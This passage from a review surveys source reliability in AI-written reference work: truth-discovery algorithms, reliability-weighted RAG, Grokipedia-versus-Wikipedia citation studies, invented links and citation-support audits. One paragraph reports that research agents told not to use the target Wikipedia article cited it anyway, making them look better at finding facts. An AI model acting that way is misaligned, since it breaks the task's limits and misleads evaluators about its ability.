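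This means that a copy can be real evidence, for example if a guidebook's writer took the lighthouse's date from another guidebook but checked it in the harbour board's logbook first. Dong and colleagues also note that copiers may verify some of what they copy. But a checked copy looks exactly like an unchecked one, so comparing the two texts can't settle how strong the evidence is. To judge that, an AI author would need to know how the writer worked.

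### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

The largest published attempt to score web pages this way is *Knowledge-Based Trust*, by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015). They used 16 programs to extract facts from more than two billion pages. Each fact had a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". This gave them 2.8 billion facts, which they used to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

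The researchers' main problem was that their extraction programs misread pages much more often than the pages were wrong. If a program extracts "Kenya" from a page that gives Obama's nationality as American, a simple truth-discovery algorithm will count the error against the page. In the researchers' example, four pages give the USA, two give Kenya and two don't mention his nationality. The five programs make so many mistakes that they extract each country 12 times, so the two answers appear equally well supported.

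To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers first estimated what each page states, giving more weight to programs that rarely extract something that isn't there. They then estimated which statements are true, giving more weight to accurate pages. They repeated these steps, using both sets of scores from each round in the next. In the example, the method correctly identifies what all eight pages state and gives the USA a probability of 99.5%. An AI author also needs to separate these errors, so that a good source doesn't lose trust when a language model misreads it.

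The researchers compared their trust scores with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Across 2,000 random websites, the two were almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. They also checked ten facts from each of 100 websites with trust scores above 0.9, and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. This is good evidence that link popularity misses many accurate sites, which matters for an AI system that relies on search rankings.

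This result is weaker evidence that the scores measure reliability in general. Most of the other 15 sites failed because their facts were trivial, and none failed because its facts were wrong. One site about Hindi films, for example, earned its score by repeating that the films are in Hindi. The researchers didn't check a similar sample of low-scoring sites. They also didn't look for copying, because nobody knew how to do that for billions of pages.

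### Reliability-aware RAG

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), Hwang, Park and colleagues adapted truth discovery to language models. Their system asks the model to answer the question using one source at a time, whereas ordinary RAG gives it passages from all sources together. A second program changes an answer to "I don't know" if the source's text doesn't support it, and a third groups answers that mean the same thing.

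The system first estimates each source's reliability on a set of test questions without an answer key. It starts by trusting all sources equally, takes a vote, rescores each source by how often it matched the winning answer, and repeats. When a user later asks a question, the system goes down the list from the most reliable source until it finds four with a relevant answer, then takes a weighted vote among them. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model had to process by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

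In the hardest test, the researchers built nine artificial sources, each right either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows how often each system, using the small language model Llama 3 8B, correctly answered questions that people had typed into Google.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Plain vote | Reliability-aware RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% |
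| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

Even with seven unreliable sources, the system did as well as one that knew every source's true reliability. This was possible because the test was designed so that unreliable sources rarely agreed with each other. Each one picked at random from nine wrong answers that the researchers had created for each question. Real sources often repeat the same falsehood, and someone can deliberately make them agree by planting a claim on many websites.

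The researchers also tried their method on two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. They asked a model to check each claim against Google News, and compared the results with verdicts from PolitiFact and other fact-checkers. The method estimated that 17.5% of the first politician's claims were true, when the real figure was 16.5%. For the second politician it estimated 53.9% instead of 60.6%, and for the X account 66.0% instead of 73.8%. These are good estimates, although the news results may have included articles reporting the fact-checkers' own verdicts. It did worst on the X account, whose recent posts had less news coverage to check them against.

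The system calculates its scores in advance, so it would keep trusting a good account after someone hacked that account. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that instead updates its scores after every question.

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) assign each type of source a reliability score by hand instead of estimating it. They then multiply that score by a measure of how well the document matches the question. On 120 health documents, this raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. The unreliable sources in this test carried labels that identified them, so the result shows that it helps to know which sources are unreliable, but not how to find out.

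One reason to calculate the weights outside the language model comes from *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models changed their beliefs more for popular sources than unpopular ones, but no more for reliable sources than unreliable ones. It did help to tell the models to evaluate reliability first.

### When agreement misleads

Truth discovery works badly when most sources share a mistake. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, tested 12 algorithms on thousands of artificial data sets. When 80% of the sources were always wrong and each question had only a few competing answers, most of the algorithms did worse than random guessing. The algorithms did better when there were more competing answers, because the wrong sources were then split among different answers.

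On yes-or-no questions, more data can't show whether sources that agree are mostly right or mostly wrong. If most sources are right 80% of the time, their pattern of agreement is exactly the same as it would be if the true and false answers were swapped and those sources were right 20% of the time. The algorithm chooses the first possibility only because it starts by assuming that sources are better than chance. A language model with a repetition bias treats a repeated statement as more likely to be true, which relies on a similar assumption without calculating reliability.

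The same problem appears when the sources are AI systems. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to 13 AI agents built on five small language models. Six agents shared one weak model and were right less than half the time. A plain vote among all 13 got 62.4% of the answers right, while a classical truth-discovery method got only 50.0% because it ranked the six weak agents as the most reliable. Looking for shared mistakes doesn't help when most of the sources belong to one dependent group, because the group's mistakes then look like the truth.

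Berti-Equille raised the score to 71.6% by counting all the agents built on one model as roughly one vote. But this only helps if the largest group is weak. In randomly chosen sets of agents whose largest group was also the most accurate, the discount usually did worse on MMLU than a plain vote. Berti-Equille tried two ways of telling these situations apart without knowing any answers, and neither worked. An AI author that discounts every group of similar sources would therefore sometimes give too little weight to its best evidence.

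Truth discovery also works poorly for sources that make few checkable claims. Google's programs could extract only one fact from each of more than a billion pages. Even five correct facts are weak evidence of reliability, since a source that is right 70% of the time will get all five right about one time in six. Google's researchers dealt with this by combining pages from the same website, but a good article on a careless site then gets the site's score. Accuracy on easily checked facts may also be a poor guide to accuracy on harder claims. A health website could earn a high score for the birth dates of famous doctors and still give bad advice about drugs.

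Questions of interpretation may have no single correct answer. If sources disagree about whether a reform succeeded, the algorithm will treat the largest group as accurate and rate the others as less reliable, although they may just define success differently. Definitions can differ even for numbers. In the sample of stock-market conflicts that Li and colleagues examined by hand, 46% arose because websites defined the same figure differently, for example by giving a dividend for a quarter instead of a year.

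Known answers help with the first two problems, because they let us measure accuracy without relying on agreement. Goldman recommends track records for this reason. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would. On Li and colleagues' flight data, an algorithm called TruthFinder improved from 79.3% to 95.7% when the researchers gave it each website's measured accuracy, although they had measured that accuracy on the same flights they used for scoring. Berti-Equille chose the agent that did best on only 20 questions with known answers, which gave 80.5% on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for the discounted vote.

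An encyclopedia can't rely on one best source for everything, but its operators could check a small sample of claims from each kind of source it uses. The sample would have to resemble the claims the encyclopedia takes from those sources. Checking birth dates on a health website, for example, wouldn't show how accurate its medical claims are.

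## Which sources do AI-written encyclopedias cite?

Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. On the same subjects, Grokipedia cites more user-written pages, more sites that Wikipedia's editors distrust, and proportionally fewer scholarly works. In some subjects it also cites news outlets that lean further to the right. The three main comparisons count different things, and two seem to contradict each other about academic sources.

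### Sites that Wikipedia's editors distrust

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis paired Grokipedia's launch articles with the Wikipedia articles of the same title, then looked up the web domain of each citation in Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
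| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Part of the ninefold difference in the last row is due to length. Grokipedia had nearly twice as many citations in total, so each article had more chances to include a bad one.

The averages also combine two different kinds of article. About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice saying that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and their text stayed close to the original. Grok had usually changed the others much more. Of the articles without the notice, 11.7% cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. By these figures, more than nine in ten of the Grokipedia articles that cited a blacklisted source lacked the notice, so most of the blacklisted sources came from Grok's rewriting.

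The notice does not always show what Grok wrote. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no notice, but it opened with the same sentences as Wikipedia's, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

Grok rewrote most articles on contested subjects. Of the 2,056 Grokipedia articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors class as controversial, 93% lacked the notice. Of the same 2,056 articles, 85.5% cited at least one generally unreliable source and 21.7% cited a blacklisted one. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Grok was also more likely to have rewritten the ones that a Wikimedia model rated highest for quality, and it tended to copy the short, undeveloped ones. An AI author that did the opposite would have done less harm, because it would have kept the articles that volunteers had worked on most and spent its effort on the neglected ones.

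Most of Grokipedia's citations, like most of Wikipedia's, lead to domains that the list doesn't rate. The comparison also covers only Grokipedia's launch articles, which made up about 15% of the site by mid-January 2026, based on the article total from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO).

### Does the list favour Wikipedia?

One objection is that Wikipedia's editors wrote the list and xAI never agreed to follow it. The editors also remove sources with bad ratings from articles, so Wikipedia would score well even if the ratings were arbitrary.

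Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with scores that don't come from Wikipedia. They used those of Lin and colleagues, who combined several sets of expert ratings of news sites into one score per domain, from 0 to 1. Domains scoring at least 0.6 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Domains scoring 0.2 or less received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations (12,522 of them), but that was three times their share on Wikipedia.

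The result for high-scoring domains is weaker than it looks. The scores come from ratings of news sites, but the percentages are shares of all citations, including those to unrated sites. An encyclopedia that cites less news will therefore have a smaller share of high-scoring sources, even if the news it cites is just as good. Grokipedia probably cites less news than Wikipedia, since mainstream outlets made up 29 of its 100 most-cited domains and 40 of Wikipedia's.

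Citing less news can't explain why the worst sites' share tripled, because it should have reduced that share too. Wikipedia's list allows a similar check. Among citations to sources it rates as either generally reliable or generally unreliable, 81% are to reliable sources on Wikipedia and 59% on Grokipedia.

The objection therefore fails for the lowest-rated sites. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. The objection is harder to dismiss for sources with middling ratings, because professional raters may share the Wikipedia editors' idea of good journalism.

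A domain's rating also can't show whether a particular citation was reasonable. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths among associates of Bill and Hillary Clinton, cites InfoWars twice. One citation is for the statement that InfoWars has published lists of such deaths, and InfoWars is good evidence for that. The other is for a sentence that describes the lists as drawn from public records and witness accounts, and an encyclopedia would need an independent source for that claim.

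### Scholarly works and user-written pages

Mehdizadeh and colleagues measured each encyclopedia's source profile, the share of its citations that goes to each kind of source. They didn't assess whether the sources were good. In September 2026 they collected nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles and Grokipedia's versions of them. They used a language model to sort the citations by type and compared its labels with human judgments on a small sample. They then repeated the analysis on 200 of Wikipedia's "vital articles", which editors have chosen for the importance of their topics.

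| Type of source | Wikipedia, most revised | Grokipedia, most revised | Wikipedia, vital | Grokipedia, vital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 26.7% | 9.9% | 61.8% | 35.8% |
| News | 43.5% | 30.9% | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Government | 8.2% | 12.4% | 8.7% | 13.1% |
| Campaign groups, charities and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% | 4.0% | 11.7% |
| Companies | 7.1% | 12.2% | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| Encyclopedias and other reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% | 10.4% | 15.6% |
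| Opinion | 2.0% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| User-written | 1.4% | 6.6% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

Each of the eight types differs in the same direction in both samples, which is good evidence that the pattern isn't due to the researchers' choice of articles. The percentages, however, depend heavily on the subject. Half of the most-revised articles are about culture, including many on athletes, entertainers and television series, and scholars have written little about most of these subjects. In articles on core topics, Grokipedia takes 36% of its citations from scholarship, so it would be wrong to give 10% as its general figure.

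Matched articles often differ less in their sources than the totals do. Grokipedia cited a smaller share of academic sources in 69% of the most-revised pairs, and an equal or larger share in the rest. The two encyclopedias cited almost the same mix of sources on Switzerland, tropical cyclones and the iPod. They differed most on subjects such as the Holocaust, the American Revolutionary War and Ayn Rand.

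The counting method probably makes Wikipedia's lead over Grokipedia in academic citations look larger than it is. If forty footnotes in a Wikipedia biography refer to different pages of one scholarly book, they count as forty academic citations, whereas each entry in Grokipedia's reference list counts once. Wikipedia's articles on Lenin and Stalin, which use many short footnotes of this kind, had 1,533 and 1,371 citations. The two encyclopedias may therefore differ less in how many different scholarly works they cite, though page-by-page footnotes make a claim much easier to check.

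Nobody outside xAI knows why the profiles differ. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe Grokipedia's steady rate of about 21 citations per 1,000 words as consistent with a mechanical quota. If there is a quota, it could explain some of the poor sources. A human editor can leave out a sentence that has no good source, but a system that must add a citation every 50 words will sometimes have to accept a bad one.

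### More academic sites but fewer academic works

Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and two, JSTOR and ResearchGate, among Wikipedia's. That seems to contradict Mehdizadeh and colleagues, who found that academic sources made up a much smaller share of citations on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

The most likely explanation is that one team counted websites and the other counted works. Wikipedia's article on Stalin cites a scholarly biography by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk and links to a scan of it on the Internet Archive. Someone counting websites would record this as a citation to a general archive, while someone counting works would record an academic book. Mehdizadeh and colleagues report that about 10% of the Wikipedia citations in their sample link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Wikipedia's editors also cite many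 books without a link, and a count of websites leaves these out.

The number of academic sites among an encyclopedia's 100 most-cited domains is also a poor measure of how often it cites academic sources. Grokipedia's top 100 domains received only 25.2% of its citations, so the 19 academic domains among them could account for a small part of the total.

The samples also differ, since one study covered the whole site at launch and the other covered only prominent articles. This could change the size of the gap in academic sourcing but probably doesn't reverse it. Even in science and technology articles, where scholarly papers are plentiful, the average share of academic sources was 25% on Grokipedia and 35% on Wikipedia.

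The ten months between the studies explain little of the difference in their results. Mehdizadeh and colleagues had copies of 69 Grokipedia articles from both November 2025 and September 2026. The share of academic sources in these articles rose only from 9.9% to 10.4%, although news fell by 3.6 percentage points and reference works rose by 2.5.

Both findings can therefore be true. Grokipedia links to a wider range of academic websites, while Wikipedia's editors cite more scholarship, much of it in books. We would expect this difference if Grok relies mainly on what it can find on the open web. Testing this would require taking a random sample of all Grokipedia articles and classifying their citations by the work cited. Until then, the count of works is the better evidence for prominent articles, and the academic share in the millions of obscure ones remains unknown.

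The two studies also appear to disagree about the number of citations. Across the whole site at launch, Grokipedia had nearly twice as many as Wikipedia, but in the 1,000 most-revised article pairs it averaged 258 per article to Wikipedia's 337. Volunteers have spent years adding references to those heavily revised Wikipedia articles, whereas many ordinary ones are short and have few. Counting every footnote separately also raises Wikipedia's total.

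### Which way did the news sources shift?

Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, examined the politics of the news outlets that each encyclopedia cites. They started with the 20,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles and, in November 2025, downloaded usable Grokipedia versions of 17,790 of them. Triedman and Mantzarlis had already covered about 50 times as many articles, although a Trinity College Dublin press release, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), calls Mohammadi and Yasseri's study the largest academic analysis of Grokipedia.

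The researchers first measured how similar the two versions of each article were in vocabulary, phrasing, meaning and style. The pairs fell into two groups, with 34% closely matched and 66% substantially rewritten by Grok. The researchers then gave each news outlet a political score from −1 (left) to 1 (right), a scale explained in an earlier version of the study, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025). An article's score is the average score of the outlets it cites, counting each outlet as often as it appears. The shift is Grokipedia's score minus Wikipedia's.

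The closely matched articles barely shifted. The rewritten ones shifted to the right on average, but many moved left, and the outlets that Grokipedia cited most in this group still leaned left overall. The rightward shift was strongest in articles on religion, history, and literature and art.

Politics is missing from that list, even though politics articles were among those Grok had changed most. Changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average for politics. Koch and Posztos found something like this in the wording of politicians' biographies. The average for Democrats hardly changed, but only because Grokipedia's text sounded more supportive of both conservatives and liberals than Wikipedia's. Nobody has yet checked whether the sources in those biographies follow the same pattern.

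The ranking of topics also seems fragile. Only religion and history appear near the top in both versions of the study. The earlier version put languages and business next, and didn't include literature and art among the strongest shifts.

A rightward shift doesn't by itself make the sources less reliable. If Wikipedia's choice of news leans left, as Yang and Colavizza found, a modest shift could make the mix of outlets more balanced. But Mohammadi and Yasseri's scores, like Yang and Colavizza's, describe an outlet's audience. They also reflect American politics and leave out every source that isn't a news outlet. The study can show that Grok chose different newspapers for some subjects, but not whether they were better or worse.

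### Sources that lead back to Grok

Some of Grokipedia's citations lead to Grok's own output. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia at launch had 1,050 links to conversations with the Grok chatbot that users had shared on X, and another 232 to Grok's account there. In one conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt. Grok described its results as partly solid and partly speculative. Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt cited the conversation for a claim about the effects of a 1999 food contamination scandal.

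Citing Grok's answer to a user is worse than citing an ordinary poor source such as a forum post, which at least comes from someone else who might know something. A model that cites its own earlier answer adds no evidence, just as Goldman's blind follower adds none by repeating what the guru says. If Grok found good sources when it answered the user, Grokipedia should have cited those instead.

Grokipedia has also begun to cite itself. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 269 citations to grokipedia.com in 29 of the 1,000 articles they studied in September 2026, including those on Iran and Israel. They found none in the November 2025 versions of the 69 articles they followed over time, but that sample is too small to show when the practice began.

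The encyclopedia rarely cites Wikipedia, the source it used most. More than half of the launch articles carried the notice crediting Wikipedia, but only about one citation in 100,000 led to Wikipedia or one of its sister sites. Readers can see from the notice that an article as a whole came from Wikipedia, but not which sentences Grok added.

### Checks of individual articles

None of these comparisons tested whether the cited pages support Grokipedia's sentences. The evidence on that comes from people who read a few articles closely. They usually chose articles because they knew the subject or expected problems, so their findings show what kinds of mistake Grok makes but not how common they are.

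In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (2025), the PolitiFact review described earlier, Tuquero focused on passages that differed from Wikipedia's. The new material cited no sources, cited pages that didn't support it, or contained misleading or opinionated claims. Copied articles could also be harder to check than the originals. Wikipedia's article about Monday had 22 references, and Grokipedia's near-identical version had none.

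In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026), Charlie Savage likewise reports that the basic facts of his biography were accurate and seemed to come from Wikipedia, his own website and his page at *The New York Times*. The invented episodes were in the criticism that Grok had added. Savage thinks Grok was trying too hard to include a conservative viewpoint, which is plausible, though he couldn't see its instructions.

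A genuine source can also be out of date. In *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, the journalist Stephen Harrison describes the entry on Steven Pruitt, who has made more edits to the English Wikipedia than anyone else. The entry listed him in a job he had left more than a year before, because he hadn't updated his LinkedIn profile. Wikipedia's article didn't have this error. A LinkedIn profile is usually good evidence of where someone has worked, so an AI author that judged only the type of source would have accepted it. To catch the error, Grok would have had to check when Pruitt last updated the profile.

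Adair provides the fullest comparison of Grokipedia's advantages and drawbacks. One Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball coach, describing a man with 19 years in the minor leagues and a Pulitzer Prize. Its article about the right person was 5,600 words long and had 32 errors, while Wikipedia's was 700 words long and had none. At Grokipedia's error rate, a 700-word article would have contained about four errors, so length doesn't explain the difference.

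Adair also found faults in Wikipedia's article on him, which emphasised trivial events over more important ones and contained no criticism of his work. He thinks Grok is good at finding details on obscure websites, and that Grokipedia adds content and context that Wikipedia often lacks. He suggests that Wikipedia's editors could use AI for this kind of search. That seems sensible, because a volunteer might never find such a detail alone but can check it in minutes once they know where it came from.

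Critics of Wikipedia have also found mistakes in Grokipedia, so the complaints about accuracy don't come only from people who opposed the project from the start. In *Grokipedia: A First Look*, Larry Sanger, the Wikipedia co-founder who wants to abolish its source blacklists, lists several types of error in Grokipedia's article about him.

### Other encyclopedia articles drafted by AI

Other AI systems also produce unsupported citations. Wiki Education runs programmes that bring in about 19% of new active editors on the English Wikipedia. In 2025 it used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check 3,078 articles by its participants. Pangram flagged 178 of them, and about half of the organisation's staff spent a month checking those by hand.

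Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that most of the flagged articles cited real, relevant sources. But more than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, Wikipedia's term for when a cited source doesn't support the text. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

This may be the most important finding in the section for an AI author, because none of the measures of source quality described above would detect the problem. An article that cites only university presses and leading journals could have an excellent source profile even if those sources support none of its claims. The claims might still be true, but readers couldn't confirm that from the citations.

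Wiki Education checked only articles that the detector had flagged, so its figures don't show how often human-written articles fail the same test. The participants were mostly new to Wikipedia, and some may have pasted in text from a chatbot that hadn't been given the source. A system that fetches each source before writing should do better. In a mid-2026 update, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) still called verifiability a central concern.

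Even translating an article that already has citations can produce unsupported text. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes how Wikipedia's editors dealt with translators from OKA, an organisation that uses language models to translate articles. The editors let the work continue but agreed to block any OKA translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for content that fails verification.

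STORM, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a system for writing Wikipedia-style articles. It simulates conversations with experts who have different perspectives, bases their answers on internet sources, and then writes an article with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes from the analysis of STORM's errors that unsupported citations and citations to nonexistent sources are separate problems. Checking that every link works would solve only the problem of nonexistent sources.

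*Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) tested newer research agents on the subjects of 100 recent "Good Articles", which Wikipedia's editors had reviewed and approved. The researchers compared the agents' writing with Wikipedia's standards, measured how many of the original article's facts each agent found, and checked whether its citations supported its statements. The agents did substantially worse than the human editors, although companies have since released stronger models.

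The researchers had told the agents not to use the Wikipedia article they were trying to match. Perplexity's agent cited it anyway for 34% of its statements, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for 23%. OpenAI's o3 did so for less than 1%, and Grok's agent never did. An agent that copies from that article will appear good at finding facts, even though it has found only one source. A rate of zero doesn't rule out copying, because an agent can cite another website that republishes Wikipedia's text.

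## How well do AI research assistants choose sources and represent them?

AI search assistants and research agents write a new answer for each question, so nobody can download their whole output and count the sources, as researchers did with Grokipedia. Auditors instead give the assistants a set of questions and check the answers. In audits from 2025 and 2026, most links worked and most led to a page on the right subject, but the page often didn't contain the claim it was cited for. These audits are much less informative about whether the assistants chose good sources.

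### Which sources do they choose?

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for research agents and found that they assess sources mainly by whether the cited page matches the claim. Any evidence that tests of this kind give about which sources an agent prefers is usually a by-product.

One such by-product is a count of citations to Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. The paper tested three models with web search on questions written by experts in 32 fields. Reddit received 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations, about 15,000 links, but less than 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. All three models answered the same questions, so the difference probably comes from OpenAI's model or its search tool. Even in the Grokipedia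 articles described earlier, user-written pages of every kind made up a much smaller share of citations. The paper doesn't report which questions led GPT-5.1 to Reddit, so it isn't clear how often Reddit was a suitable source.

Earlier work found that when models cited papers from memory, without searching, about 90% of the real papers they cited were among the most-cited tenth of the literature. This bias toward highly cited papers would do the most harm on recent findings, which other researchers haven't had time to cite.

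The wording of a question may also affect which sources an agent finds. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked several systems 168 questions on disputed subjects, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. In August 2025, 55% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 95% of those from Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper. Some of these answers may have been one-sided because the question asked for only one side. The measure also describes the text of the answers rather than their sources, but an agent that searches for reasons why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels will mostly find pages that agree.

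A long list of sources isn't evidence of wide reading either. In the same tests, the research mode of YouChat, an AI search assistant, listed 57 sources per report on average but cited only a third of them. GPT-5's deep research mode listed 18 and cited them all.

Some agents don't open the pages they cite. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 18 times each. The agent built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra opened official documents and searched within them. The one built on Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 had a tool for opening pages but never used it, and wrote all its reports from search results. Excerpts in search results can be useful, but they may leave out a qualification that appears later on the page. This was a single task about two heavily documented companies, so the claude-sonnet-5 agent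 might open pages when information is harder to find.

In some runs, Sharma and Suchdev asked the agents to pay special attention to growth or resilience. The Anthropic agent's search terms changed with the request, and in four runs about resilience it searched for credit ratings, cited them and used them to compare the companies. Otherwise, the researchers detected no difference in either agent's searches or in the sources it found and cited. With six runs per request, they could have missed a small effect. Still, telling an agent which topic matters seems to be a weak way to change its sources. Anthropic had more success with its own research agent when it gave the agent instructions about source quality.

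*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of problem in a catalogue of errors based on agents' logs. "Surface-level skimming" means relying on search excerpts without opening the page. "Sourcing bias" means relying on sources the agent found early or saw displayed prominently, without checking them against others that disagree.

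### Do the cited pages exist?

A language model can write a plausible web address that has never existed. The researchers who noticed GPT-5.1's use of Reddit tested every link in a set of reports, then looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, so they counted a dead link as invented only if the archive had no copy.

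Ten systems had written the reports for the 100 research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The table gives results for eight of these systems, all of which now have newer versions.

| System | Links checked | Dead links | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
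| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The researchers conclude that research agents invent links more often than models that only search (10.7% against 4.8%). But that result depends on Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented fewer than most of the search-only models.

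They also call their figures lower bounds, which seems too confident. The archive doesn't hold every page that ever existed, so some of the links they counted as invented must have worked at some point.

Some dead links are invented, while others lead to pages that have disappeared. None of GPT-4.1's or GPT-4o's dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that these models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI Deep Research did have an archived copy, so that agent had probably found real pages through an out-of-date search index. A system could prevent most invented links by citing only addresses it has visited. It also needs to test each link before publishing to avoid citing pages that have disappeared.

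The researchers compared the share of dead links across fields, using the experts' questions and the three newer models. This share, which includes both invented links and old links that no longer work, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate in mathematics was 4.0%.

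The researchers wrote a small program called urlhealth, which tests links and looks up dead ones in the archive. They let the three models use it on 435 of the questions and replace any bad links. By their headline figures, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The improvement is clearly large, but the final rates are uncertain. A more detailed breakdown in the paper classes 1.8% of the links that GPT-5.1 proposed as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6% unless the model removed some of them later. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% led to a page that was live or merely blocked.

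The model also has to act on the program's warnings. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad.

This experiment measured only whether links worked. The live page that replaces an invented link may not contain the claim, so an AI author that uses such a program should check again after every replacement that the cited page supports the claim.

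### Does the page support the claim?

To measure citation support, an auditor splits a report into claims and compares each one with the page it cites. Suppose a report says, "The Marrick Point light entered service in 1876. Its keepers lived in a cottage beside the tower," with one link after the second sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) treats a link as covering all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so both claims are checked against that page. A program tests whether the link works, and a language model then judges whether the page is on the same topic and whether it supports the facts. If the page describes the cottage but gives no opening date, both claims pass the first two checks, but only the claim about the cottage passes the third.

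Du and colleagues use a similar method, except that a language model also picks out the claims. If a report repeats a fact and cites the same page each time, they count it once, so an agent can't raise its score by repeating itself.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compare each statement with every source the agent listed, as well as the one it cited. This shows when an agent had found the right page but cited the wrong one. In their worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The answer could have cited a supporting source in ten places, so its "citation thoroughness" is 4/10.

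*DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 tasks from the AI search company Perplexity, also tests whether the agent cited the documents it should have. Each task has about 39 criteria, written by doctors, lawyers, financial analysts and other experts. About five of these concern citing primary documents, and a report's citation score is the weighted share of these citation criteria that it meets.

| Audit | Date | What it scores | Results |
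|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | June 2025 | Claims that the cited page supports | Perplexity Deep Research 90%, Grok Deeper Search 84%, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research 81%, OpenAI Deep Research 78% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | Citations that the page supports | Deep research modes of GPT-5 79%, YouChat 72%, Perplexity 58% and Gemini 50%; Copilot Think Deeper 62% |
| *DRACO* | February 2026 | Experts' criteria for citations | Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.6 65%, Claude Opus 4.6 alone 56%, Gemini Deep Research 52%, OpenAI Deep Research (o3) 46% |
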